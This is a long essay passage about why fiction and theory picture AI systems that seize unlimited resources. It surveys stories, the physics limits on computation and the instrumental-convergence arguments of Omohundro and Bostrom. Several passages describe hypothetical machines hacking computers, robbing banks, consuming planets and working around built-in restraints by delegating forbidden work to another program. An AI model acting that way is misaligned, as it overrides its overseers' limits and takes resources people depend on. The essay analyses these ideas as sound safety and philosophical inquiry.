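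CelestAI keeps its promise to everyone it was built to serve, but it seeks ever more resources because its goal has no point at which those people's values are satisfied enough. The story would end differently if the machine had a satiable goal, one that limited resources can fully or almost fully meet.

### Machines that take very little

Broderick (2012) describes the artificial intelligences of singularity fiction as "rogue, benign, or simply — there". The computer in Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) is simply there, with no wish to rule. The American military builds a series of ever more capable computers to plan its wars, but the fourteenth stops cooperating because it considers war and violence illogical, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction*. Golem could keep improving itself but pauses for a while because a much greater mind could no longer talk to people. It uses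 the time to lecture scientists condescendingly on the shortcomings of human evolution, and then falls silent.

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, the operating system on his computer. She outgrows him, and near the end she admits that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. She and the other operating systems have written an upgrade that lets them run without matter, and they leave. Jonze doesn't explain how anything could compute without matter, so the film avoids the question of resources by assuming that the machines no longer need physical ones.

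Iain M. Banks gave the question more thought in his Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. Minds, artificial intelligences far more intelligent than humans, run a society where nobody lacks anything. Most of its people live on Orbitals, which are huge spinning rings. In a 1994 essay, Banks calculated that the matter in one planet like the Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times the Earth's surface. The Culture can therefore leave most planets alone. It has abundant energy, and its Minds find much of their entertainment in simulating imaginary universes. But Banks didn't think that restraint came automatically with intelligence or technology. His later novels also contain swarms of runaway replicators, which more responsible civilisations have to keep under control.

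In Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), it is humans whose demand for resources keeps growing. Two drunk technicians ask the computer Multivac whether anyone can reverse the running down of the universe, and it replies that it has insufficient data. People keep asking its successors for trillions of years. They become immortal, double in number every ten years and fill galaxy after galaxy, while the computer moves most of itself into hyperspace, outside ordinary space. It collects data throughout the story without depriving anyone of anything. After humanity and the stars are gone, it finds the answer and uses it to start a new universe.

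### Cave and Dihal's 300 works

Twelve hand-picked stories can't show how common each kind is. The broadest study of this fiction is by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. According to Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, they surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted them into four pairs, each a hope with a matching fear. A hope tends to turn into its matching fear when people lose control of the machine.

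| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI keeps people alive | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more machine than human |
| Ease: AI does the work | Obsolescence: people lose their place |
| Gratification: AI fulfils every desire | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: that power turns on its owners |

None of the study's categories concerns resources. *The Matrix* would fit under uprising, but so would a war in which the machines only wanted humans gone. *Friendship is Optimal* fits better under gratification and alienation, although its machine has the largest appetite for resources of all. The study therefore doesn't measure how often fictional machines seek resources, but it suggests that this appetite is not one of the basic fears in these works. The claim also applies only to English-language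 Western stories, a narrower scope than the number 300 implies.

In *Scary Robots*, the same researchers, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom to test how familiar the eight ideas were. They described the uprising as computers becoming "more powerful than us", and 44 per cent of respondents had heard of it. It worried 45 per cent and excited 7 per cent, and 30 per cent thought it likely. The researchers did not ask about an appetite for matter and energy, which is different from power over people. When 622 people described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction, and every specific work they named was a film or television series.

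### What a hungry machine does for a story

The simplest explanation is that plots need conflict. The anthropologist Beth Singler says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that "dystopia can be fun". In the same piece, Dihal similarly calls Asimov's Laws of Robotics a storytelling device. These laws are supposed to stop his robots from harming people.

Writers can create conflict without a hungry machine. The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) rebel against their servitude, and the computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) tortures the last humans out of hatred. In the novel *Colossus* (1966), a defence computer seizes the world to end war, and in the film *Her* the drama comes from a break-up. But hunger is one of the few motives that would lead a machine to destroy humanity without hating it. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared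 the danger from AI to a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill, though its engineers have nothing against ants.

Consumption also lets a novelist show a mind whose thoughts are impossible to write, for example by describing a planet it has consumed. Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) does this on a smaller scale. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* recounts how a few hackers fight an artificial intelligence called the Mailman inside the world's computer networks. Both sides seize processing power from everywhere they can, and outside cyberspace the battle appears as power failures and market crashes.

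If this were the main reason, machines that talk to people should be less hungry than those that don't. The two lists mostly fit this pattern. Golem lectures, Samantha chats, the Culture's Minds are among the wittiest characters in their books, and Multivac answers questions. Gray goo and the minds around Stross's sun can't hold a conversation with an ordinary human. CelestAI is the clear exception. It talks constantly, charms nearly everyone, and still consumes the stars, so Iceman evidently had some other reason for making it hungry.

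### Older tales and conquest

Some of the pattern is much older than computers. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence* dismisses the machine that turns the world into paperclips as "very early science fiction", taken straight from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", Goethe's poem of 1797. In the poem, an apprentice enchants a broom to carry water but forgets the word that stops it. He splits it with an axe, and both halves keep fetching water. The broom has one goal, no limit on pursuing it, and a way to replicate.

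Stories about artificial servants did not have to give them an appetite for resources. The Royal Society traces imagined intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, where golden handmaidens help the god Hephaestus walk and want nothing for themselves.

Conquest was another model for the hungry machine. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Martians invade because their own planet is cooling, and they feed on human blood. Before the first attack, the narrator reminds readers that European settlers had wiped out the Tasmanians. Wells was thinking of a history in which better-equipped people took land from others, and it would be natural for later writers to give a superior machine the same behaviour. Writers did not have to follow this model, and Campbell, who had the same history available, left his machines without greed.

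### The charge of projection

In December 2017, two science fiction writers made a sharper criticism, arguing that people in the technology business imagine resource-hungry machines because they work for companies that behave the same way. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, began with an example from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, which *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) reproduces. An AI given the task of picking strawberries redesigns itself to pick more, and eventually covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang observed that this machine grows exponentially and eliminates its competitors, as every start-up would like to do. In a passage quoted by Boucher, he called the scenario "a form of unchecked capitalism, disguised as a superintelligent AI".

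Chiang also objected to the scenario itself. The strawberry machine is clever enough to defeat humanity, yet it never considers whether its plan is a good idea, something most adults can do. He found the same lack of insight in corporations. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis will answer that the machine might well consider this, but would judge the plan by how many strawberries it produced.

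In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a speech he gave in Leipzig, Stross (2018) calls companies "very old, very slow AIs" because they are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they pursue goals. Musk fears a paperclip maximiser, but Stross describes Tesla as a battery maximiser and SpaceX as a maximiser of payload in orbit. He also says that the car industry, together with oil, road-building and insurance, forms a system that kills about one and a quarter million people a year in accidents as a side effect of selling cars. Boing Boing (2017) took both writers to mean that business leaders are projecting fears of their own companies onto computers.

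The idea that writers project their own economic system onto machines fits some of the fiction well. *Accelerando* is about an economy that has outgrown people, although Stross did this on purpose, so it is more satire than unconscious projection. Banks, a socialist, wrote about machines that live in a society without money and aren't greedy. Lem's *Golem XIV* fits, but *The Invincible*, which he also wrote in communist Poland, has one of the earliest swarms of replicators in fiction. Asimov lived in the United States during a long economic boom, but in his fiction people do the expanding.

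In his master's thesis, *The Technological Singularity*, Stephens (2015) argues more broadly that the singularity often works as a projection of late capitalism. He also notes that in the early twentieth century the historian Henry Adams proposed a formula for the acceleration of progress based on how much coal a society burned. The habit of measuring progress by consumption therefore predates both electronic computers and Silicon Valley.

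The psychologist Steven Pinker blames a different human trait, the desire to dominate. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argues that people who fear a takeover confuse this desire with intelligence. The two go together in *Homo sapiens* because we evolved by natural selection, which is competitive, but an engineer can build an intelligent machine without giving it any desire for power. This is a good objection to films such as *The Terminator* (1984), where a defence system becomes self-aware and immediately decides to exterminate humanity. It has less force against *Universal Paperclips*, where the machine does not seek status and would make clips even on an empty planet.

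The main reply to all three critics is that a machine could seek resources without hungering for them. Matter and energy are useful for many goals, so a machine might gather them purely as a means. People who make this argument also accept Pinker's premise that intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants. They disagree with the critics about whether usefulness is enough to make a machine act.

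Stross comes close to conceding part of the reply. He says that companies with very different purposes all pursue revenue, which he calls by its technical name, instrumental convergence. But his reason is specific to companies, which go bankrupt or get eaten by "a bigger predator" if they make no money. A machine with no rivals and no bills would not be under that pressure. Stross also says that real companies have several aims and that regulation restrains them, if imperfectly, which makes them less single-minded than the machine in the thought experiment.

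We know that a few of these works began with a technical argument. Lantz based his game on a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003, about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. *Friendship is Optimal* grew out of online discussions of the same argument. Iceman was illustrating a claim about goals, which explains why CelestAI is both talkative and hungry. That argument can't explain *Blood Music* or *The Matrix*. Ideas have also passed from fiction into technical writing. According to Popular Science, Vinge's 1993 paper cited a story by Greg Bear to illustrate how fast the change might come.

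No single cause explains both lists. The need to portray a mind that can't be shown directly explains more of the pattern than the need for conflict does, while satire of business or a technical argument explains particular works. For many of the stories, there is no way to tell which reason mattered most to the author.

### What the origin of an idea can show

The Popular Science essay dismisses the singularity as a faith because a science fiction writer proposed it in the language of science fiction. This is a weak argument. Tim Berners-Lee has named Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which the telephone network wakes up and takes over the world, as one of his inspirations for the World Wide Web, and the Web still works. The essay has better points that don't depend on where the idea came from, such as AI researchers' long record of failed predictions. Its claim that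 engineers were only building better specialised systems is much weaker now that one language model can write code, translate and work on mathematics.

The origin of a belief matters when the belief has no other support. Suppose a reader thinks, leaving fiction aside, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a superintelligence would seek resources without limit. She then watches many films about greedy machines and raises her estimate to 40 per cent. If writers would have made those films just as often whether the claim was true or false, the films are no evidence either way, and she should return to 10 per cent. She has no reason to drop to zero, because discounting the films doesn't affect any other reasons she has for the belief.

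The same test applies to comforting stories. Banks may have wanted a kind future, and audiences may prefer a superintelligence that leaves peacefully, as in *Her*. Critics of capitalism may be quick to see capitalism in a strawberry-picking robot. These motives don't make the views false.

Fiction can still help people examine an idea. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that it lets the public reason about feared scenarios, so that readers can dismiss unfounded fears and consider ones that first seemed far-fetched. Readers can dismiss the fear in *The Matrix*, for example, because simple arithmetic shows that its power plant would use more energy than it produced. Other gaps are harder to notice. In *True Names*, Vinge takes only a few paragraphs near the end to explain that the Mailman began as a government security program that someone forgot to delete and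 that slowly grew. The computers in *Colossus* and *The Terminator* also become self-aware with hardly any explanation. How a machine develops a mind is the hardest step to explain, and leaving it out doesn't spoil a story but does make a forecast incomplete.

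## What thinking costs in energy, matter and heat

The minds in *Accelerando* take planets apart to build computers. A real machine would need to do this only if it had an enormous amount of thinking to do, or if thinking used a great deal of energy and matter. Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed for one part of thinking, erasing information, and that minimum is tiny.

### The cost of erasing a bit

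A bit is a piece of memory that holds either 0 or 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy this takes:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and is unrelated to the k in the growth equation. T is the temperature in kelvins, which count upwards from absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

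*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) derives the limit from the second law of thermodynamics and the conservation of energy. Entropy measures how many arrangements a system might be in. A thousand bits of unknown value have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, but only one after erasure. Under the second law, total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy that leaves the memory has to go somewhere else, usually into the surroundings as heat. The warmer the surroundings, the more heat it takes to carry away the same entropy. Because energy is conserved, the computer has to supply that heat.

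A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's limit, that power would allow about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second, and the Sun's whole output would allow about 10⁴⁷. Nobody knows how many erasures a human mind needs. If it needs 10¹⁶ a second, the minimum power is about 0.00003 watts, and a mind doing a million times as many could run on 29 watts, less than many laptops use. As far as this limit is concerned, a superintelligence doesn't have to be large or use much power.

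Present chips use far more energy than the physical minimum. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation. At the minimum, that energy would erase about 240 million bits at room temperature. One operation passes through many logic gates, perhaps a thousand, so the chip uses very roughly 240,000 times the minimum. Newer chips are more efficient, but only by a small factor. Better hardware could therefore let a machine do much more computation before it needed more power.

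### Computing without erasing

A computer can also avoid most erasures. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so it loses information when it outputs 0, because any of three pairs of inputs could have produced that result. A reversible gate keeps enough information to work out its inputs from its output.

A reversible computer fills its memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would use the energy it had saved. Instead, it can copy out the answer and run the calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a paper on computers the size of planets, reports that any calculation can be made reversible in this way with slightly more time and memory.

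Some energy losses remain. Correcting an error is irreversible because it turns many possible wrong states into the same right one. Clearing information about the outside world from memory also loses energy, because the computer can't reverse the events that produced it. Bennett and colleagues point out that driving a calculation forwards causes a kind of friction, and that the energy lost per step halves if each step takes twice as long.

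Cold reduces errors as well as the energy needed to erase a bit. The chance that random heat will flip a stored bit is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that holds the bit in place. For a barrier of 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the strength of a molecular bond, this factor is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at 300 K and about 10⁻²¹ at 150 K.

### The best possible kilogram

No one knows how to make computronium, the ideal computing material of *Accelerando*, but the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated an upper limit on its speed and memory in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). He imagined a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. In quantum mechanics, the more energy a system has, the faster it can change from one distinguishable state to another. If all of the computer's mass counts as energy, it can perform up to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits.

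This "ultimate laptop" would be at about a billion kelvins inside and would contain as much energy as 21 megatons of TNT. Nearly all its operations would have to be reversible, because if each one erased a bit at that temperature, the laptop would need the output of about 14 billion Suns.

A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, argues that gravity lowers the limit by a factor of a thousand for calculations done in parallel and a billion for those done one step at a time. It also estimates that a more realistic computer, which stores its information in atomic nuclei, could perform about 10³⁹ operations a second. Even this is far beyond anything engineers know how to build. But if they came anywhere close, a single kilogram could do more computing than all the planet's present hardware, so a machine would have little reason to dismantle a planet for extra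 matter.

### A brain the size of a planet

Sandberg's paper describes larger machines made of less exotic material. Zeus, his "Jupiter brain", is a ball of diamond-like carbon 18,000 kilometres across, with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It could not be much bigger, because beyond about 19,500 kilometres across, its own gravity would crush diamond. The processors fill only the outermost 1,350 metres. Almost everything underneath is cabling, since connections between distant processors take up far more room than the processors do.

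Zeus uses very little energy for its size. At its working temperature of 4 K, it can radiate only about 10¹⁰ watts into space, roughly the output of ten large power stations. That is enough to erase 2.6 × 10³² bits a second, but the processors perform about 10⁴⁹ operations a second, so only about one operation in 40 quadrillion can erase a bit. A mind built like this would need a huge amount of carbon, which Sandberg suggests taking from giant planets or stars, but hardly any of the Sun's energy.

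### Shells round a star

The futurist Robert Bradbury proposed a design that uses far more energy, the Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls. It would consume the entire output of a star, about 10²⁶ watts, and all the useful building material of a solar system, about 10²⁶ kilograms (Bradbury 1999). The innermost shell is a swarm of solar collectors and computers that runs on starlight and gives off waste heat. A wider, colder shell runs on that heat and gives off cooler heat, and so on outwards until the heat is too cool to be useful.

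Landauer's limit implies that if every shell were a perfect engine, the total number of erasures would depend almost entirely on the temperature of the outermost shell, so reusing the heat gains less than one might expect. Cooling that shell from 300 K to 50 K would allow about six times as many erasures. But a colder surface gives off much less heat per square metre, so the shell would need about 1,300 times the area and would lie about twice as far from the Sun as Neptune. *Matrioshka Brain*, a short University of Leicester paper by Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017), estimated that such a structure could have 9 × 10¹⁸ times the computing power of the fastest supercomputer of the day, but would take more resources than are currently available.

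### Heat and delay

Zeus and the Matrioshka brain differ so much because heat and delay push a designer in opposite directions. A solid computer makes heat throughout its volume but loses it only from its surface. If its radius doubles, it makes eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface. The human brain produces about 15 kilowatts of heat per cubic metre. A solid ball producing heat at this rate and losing it only by radiation would have a surface temperature of 1,000 K at a radius of 11 metres.

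Denser hardware makes the problem worse. Sandberg considered a molecular computer with 10¹² bits in each cubic centimetre, all switching 10¹⁵ times a second. If every switch erased a bit, each cubic centimetre would give off nearly 3 million watts, and the material would vaporise. Bradbury (1999) objected to Jupiter brains on similar grounds in a mailing-list post, *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, arguing that nothing the size of Jupiter could use a star's full power without melting. The arithmetic supports him, since a ball that size would have to be at about 18,000 K, three times as hot as the Sun's surface, to radiate the Sun's whole output. Bradbury added that pumping coolant through such a large solid body would waste most of its energy.

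Spreading the computer out solves the heat problem but slows communication between its parts. Light takes 42 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter and about 1,000 seconds to cross a shell as wide as the Earth's orbit. A processor that takes a step every picosecond, a trillionth of a second, would take 42 billion steps while a signal crossed an Earth-sized brain. For a mind that ran a million times faster than ours, a message across the shell would seem to take about 32 years.

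The human brain also has delays, which *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* puts at between a few milliseconds and 100 milliseconds, while neurons fire at most about 100 times a second. Sandberg notes that the brain copes by leaving fast work to local circuits that slower systems supervise. He thinks a much larger mind could add more layers of supervision, with the highest running very slowly. An outsider might reasonably call the result a society of minds instead of one mind.

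In another post, *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* (1999), Bradbury accepted that growing larger brings diminishing returns. Later in the discussion of Jupiter brains, he suggested that a compact brain might be quickest for a limited set of problems and that shells were best for the largest ones. A machine therefore has a reason to stay small if it needs a single fast train of thought, but loses little by spreading across a solar system if it runs a trillion separate simulations.

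### How heat slows replicators

Heat also limits machines on the Earth's surface, whether or not they think. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes a 1969 warning by the climatologist Mikhail Budyko that nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. He wrote that if energy use kept growing at the rate of his day, in less than two hundred years this heat would be comparable to the energy arriving from the Sun. The effect of waste heat on the climate is still negligible compared with that of carbon emissions.

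Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, applied the same physics to gray goo. He asked how fast microscopic machines could turn all life on Earth into copies of themselves. If heat and travel were no obstacle, one machine and its descendants, each copying itself every 100 seconds, would finish in about two hours.

Freitas estimated that self-replicating machines would release about 100 million joules for each kilogram of living matter they rebuilt into copies of themselves. The Earth has roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so rebuilding all of it would release 5 × 10²³ joules. If warming were limited to 4°C, the planet could shed about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun. At that rate the process would take about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which Freitas gives as around 20 months. Faster replicators would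 make the world hotter and be easier to detect.

If the replicators kept the Earth at 300 K, the limit would force them to slow down after converting 0.001 per cent of living matter. The remaining 17 doublings would then take about seven months instead of half an hour.

These times depend heavily on the figure of 100 million joules. Drexler, who named gray goo, thought nearly reversible chemistry might release only a thousandth as much heat. In that case the last doubling could take less than twenty minutes without boiling the water in the machines' food. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. He also noted that plants, after billions of years of evolution, use about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

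Peter McCluskey objected that replicators could destroy life without converting all of it. They might turn a tenth of the living matter around them into copies and store the rest, which would let them spread about ten times as fast for the same heat. This is a strong objection to using Freitas's figures to measure danger, but the figures still give a limit on how fast a machine could turn the biosphere into something else.

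### Waiting for a colder universe

Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilisation might put off most of its thinking until the universe is colder. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) uses this idea to explain why we see no aliens. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 K, and it cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will level off near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, where a joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By this reckoning, turning the Earth's mass into energy then could power more computation than the whole observable universe could now. Advanced civilisations may therefore be aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer.

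The full gain may be out of reach. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors, so a civilisation might sensibly start computing when the universe reaches that temperature, in about 270 billion years. Before going dormant, these civilisations expand to secure raw materials. Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that some might stay at home if their goals were limited enough that local resources could eventually satisfy them.

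Bennett, a pioneer of reversible computing, and his co-authors replied that the argument is wrong about what a computer uses up. The scarce resource is negentropy, the difference between a system's maximum entropy and its actual entropy, rather than energy, which is never destroyed. Erasing one bit of memory takes one bit of negentropy at any temperature.

Two blocks of stone, one at 400 K and the other at 200 K, each need 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. Heat flowing from the hot block to the cold one can drive an engine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the stone. By the time both blocks reach 300 K, the engine can have erased about 1.2 × 10²⁵ bits. That number is the same whether the sky is at 3 K or far colder, because none of the entropy goes into the sky. The universe is full of such temperature differences, so a civilisation could use them now and lose nothing.

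Waiting helps a civilisation only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up the differences within it. Bennett and colleagues add that the cooling of the universe is another reason to take matter, even matter that is useless as fuel. A civilisation could use it to build insulated containers that trap some of today's radiation, which would later be warmer than the sky and could drive an engine. If they are right, the physics that seemed to favour waiting is instead a reason to collect as much matter as possible, at least for a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible.

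### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart thinks that advanced civilisations shrink, an idea he calls the transcension hypothesis. In *the goodness of the universe*, Smart (2021) writes that advanced intelligence everywhere may be bound to move into "inner space". In the abstract of his 2012 paper on the hypothesis, quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), he predicts ever smaller, denser and more efficient computing that ends in something like a black hole. Such a civilisation would have little use for other inhabited planets.

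Lloyd's figures only partly support the case for computing with black holes. If his one-kilogram computer were squeezed into a black hole, it would still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but its memory would fall from about 10³¹ bits to 4 × 10¹⁶. Signals would take less time to cross it, which would help a single train of thought but matter much less for many separate ones. Sandberg estimates that a black hole that small would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Larger ones last longer, but physicists disagree about whether anyone could get the answers out.

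More efficient computing doesn't have to mean less computing overall either. Better algorithms have greatly reduced the computing needed to train an AI model, but companies have kept buying more chips. A civilisation could make its computers as dense as possible and still want more matter to build more of them. Smart's trend would also have to hold for every civilisation to explain an empty sky, and even a few exceptions would make it a poor guide to what one particular machine would do.

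### How much thinking a machine would want

Physics lets us calculate the resources a given amount of thinking requires, but the amount of thinking depends on the goal. A machine with the goal of proving one theorem might finish on a few watts and stop. One with the goal of creating as many happy minds as possible could use every star it reached, however efficient its hardware. In his 1999 paper, Sandberg expects growth because the parts of a civilisation compete with one another for limited resources. The aestivation paper assumes that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, so its civilisations would have a reason to collect them regardless of the thermodynamics.

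## The argument that almost any goal calls for resources

The assumption that nearly all goals benefit from more resources comes from an argument about agents, which several writers built up in the 2000s and 2010s. Its steps are:

1. A sufficiently advanced machine is an agent. It has a final goal and picks the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Everything an agent does, including thinking, takes space, time, matter and usable energy.
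3. For almost any final goal, an agent with more of these can achieve the goal more fully, sooner or with greater certainty.
4. Acquiring resources is therefore an instrumental goal for agents with very different final goals. They will pursue it unless their goals or circumstances give them a reason not to.
5. People live on such resources, use them and consist of them. An agent whose goal gives people no weight has no reason of its own to leave them any.

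None of these steps depends on greed, hatred or a wish to dominate, so Pinker's point that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power does not refute the argument. The argument is more open to challenge on whether advanced machines would be agents of this kind, and whether almost any goal would call for resources.

### Omohundro's drives

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) tried to show that self-improvement would make very different AI systems, such as the neural networks and rule-based theorem provers of the day, behave like the agent in the first step. He gave the example of a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. The traveller could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel and gaining nothing even by their own standards. A machine that could inspect its own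 design would look for such faults and remove them, including those no rival had yet exploited. Omohundro then relied on a theorem from economics that an agent without such faults behaves as an expected-utility maximiser.

This pressure may be weaker than the theorem suggests. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) discusses agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability, so that a bookmaker could offer them a set of bets on which they were certain to lose money overall. An agent that never bets, or expects to meet no such bookmaker, loses little by keeping its faulty beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. The theorem also doesn't specify what the agent maximises.

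For the second step, Omohundro named four basic resources: space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). He described a rational machine as a device that converts these resources into expected utility. A machine that seeks wealth will use its resources to earn money and one that seeks peace will use them for diplomacy, but both can achieve more with more resources.

His standard illustration is a chess robot. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes one whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It could get computing power for its algorithms by breaking into computers, and money for chess books and tutors by robbing banks, and nothing in its goal counts against either. It would rather have resources sooner, because it can use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. It also has a reason to leave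 the planet ("the damn thing wants to build a spaceship", as Omohundro told an audience in 2007), since most matter and energy lie beyond the Earth.

The same robot would also try to waste less. Finding a better search algorithm uses resources once, but the algorithm saves them in every later game. But a robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible will use whatever it saves to play more chess, so efficiency doesn't end its demand for resources.

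Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008, defines them narrowly as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A designer could therefore give a machine a goal with a built-in limit on the resources it may use. Omohundro thought the machine would still be under pressure to find more, and that it would treat crude restraints as problems to solve. In a talk in Memphis in March 2008, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagined a machine built to be revolted by the thought of changing its own code, which might build another program to do the forbidden work.

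Bostrom accepted the idea but found the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He noted that most adults in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to fill in a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The comparison is a poor fit for fictional machines that keep acquiring resources, since most people stop once they have filed the returns they owe.

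Omohundro later reduced each drive to a single sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). The one about resources is that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, you should try to get more resources. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this kind of reasoning, but that members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to shout that economics doesn't describe intelligence.

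The sentence is hard to deny because it applies only when more resources would help. It doesn't apply to a program that has to win one game tonight against a beginner, if its present computer is certain to win. Omohundro mentioned exceptions himself, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but he called such goals "perverse" and thought they didn't matter for most real systems. Winning one easy game isn't a perverse goal, though. Goals that limited resources can satisfy need a separate discussion, including the large question of how common they are.

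### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He called several instrumental goals convergent because reaching them would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Some philosophers accept that these goals are useful but do not think it follows that many agents are likely to pursue them.

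Besides resources, his list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence and better technology. He considered an obvious objection to including resources. People gather far more than they need largely for social reasons, such as status, friends and influence. A superintelligence without competitors would have none of these motives, so it might settle for enough hardware to run its mind and perhaps a pleasant virtual world.

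Bostrom thought this conclusion unwarranted because of what advanced technology could do with raw matter and energy. Extra computers could run the machine faster or for longer. Extra material could become backups and defences, and these projects could easily use up more than one planet. Expansion would also take less effort. Once a machine could build a self-copying probe, it would need only one successful launch to start settling a large part of the observable universe, provided nobody already lived there. Even resources of slight value would then be worth acquiring.

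He applied this even to an agent that cares only about a small volume of space, such as its home planet. It could still use distant matter to defend the planet and to build computers that worked out how to run it better. Caring less about the future wouldn't make an agent stop gathering resources either. If a benefit a thousand years away counts for very little today, the resources spent launching a probe in a thousand years count for correspondingly little, so the comparison between them hardly changes.

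Bostrom acknowledged that these examples depend on expansion being easy. Agents without the technology to gather resources easily, or to turn raw matter into something useful, may often find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. An agent that starts late may find that others have taken everything within reach. He added that the reasons for acquiring resources become harder to work out, in ways nobody yet fully understands, for a superintelligence that suspects it has powerful rivals. His case for unlimited acquisition is strongest for a single machine with no serious opponent, which makes it much narrower than a claim about every intelligent system.

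If correct, the thesis would also count against Vinge's view that nothing beyond the singularity is knowable. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, compare a superintelligence to a very strong chess program. A weaker player cannot predict the program's next move but can predict with great confidence that it will win. Similarly, someone might predict that a machine would gather resources without knowing which ones or how. The chess prediction works because we know the program is trying to win. If nobody knows a machine's goal, the prediction about resources is only as reliable as the claim that nearly all goals call for them.

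### Primes, paperclips and atoms

The best-known examples are older than Omohundro's paper. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe one from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. In a larger version, Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* has the machine turn all the matter in the Solar System into computronium, and says only that the idea may have come from Minsky. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used the name "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" in a mailing-list message of 30 April 2001.

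A machine whose goal is to find a proof would use matter only as a means, since the proof itself takes up very little. Suppose it estimates that it has a 90 per cent chance of finding one with its present hardware and a 99 per cent chance with hardware made from a whole planet. If a proof is worth one point and nothing else affects its score, taking the planet raises the expected score from 0.90 to 0.99. The machine therefore takes the planet, even though it would probably have succeeded anyway. Any deduction above 0.09 points, such as a penalty for harming people, would reverse the decision.

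A paperclip maximiser also needs matter to make the paperclips themselves. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2003 paper by Bostrom that inspired Lantz's game, first uses the machine to show that an artificial mind needn't have human motives. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers create one by accident when they make a mistake in designing its goal, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom described that outcome in half a sentence and gave no general argument that other goals would lead to it. Omohundro later made that argument, as did Bostrom in a 2012 paper.

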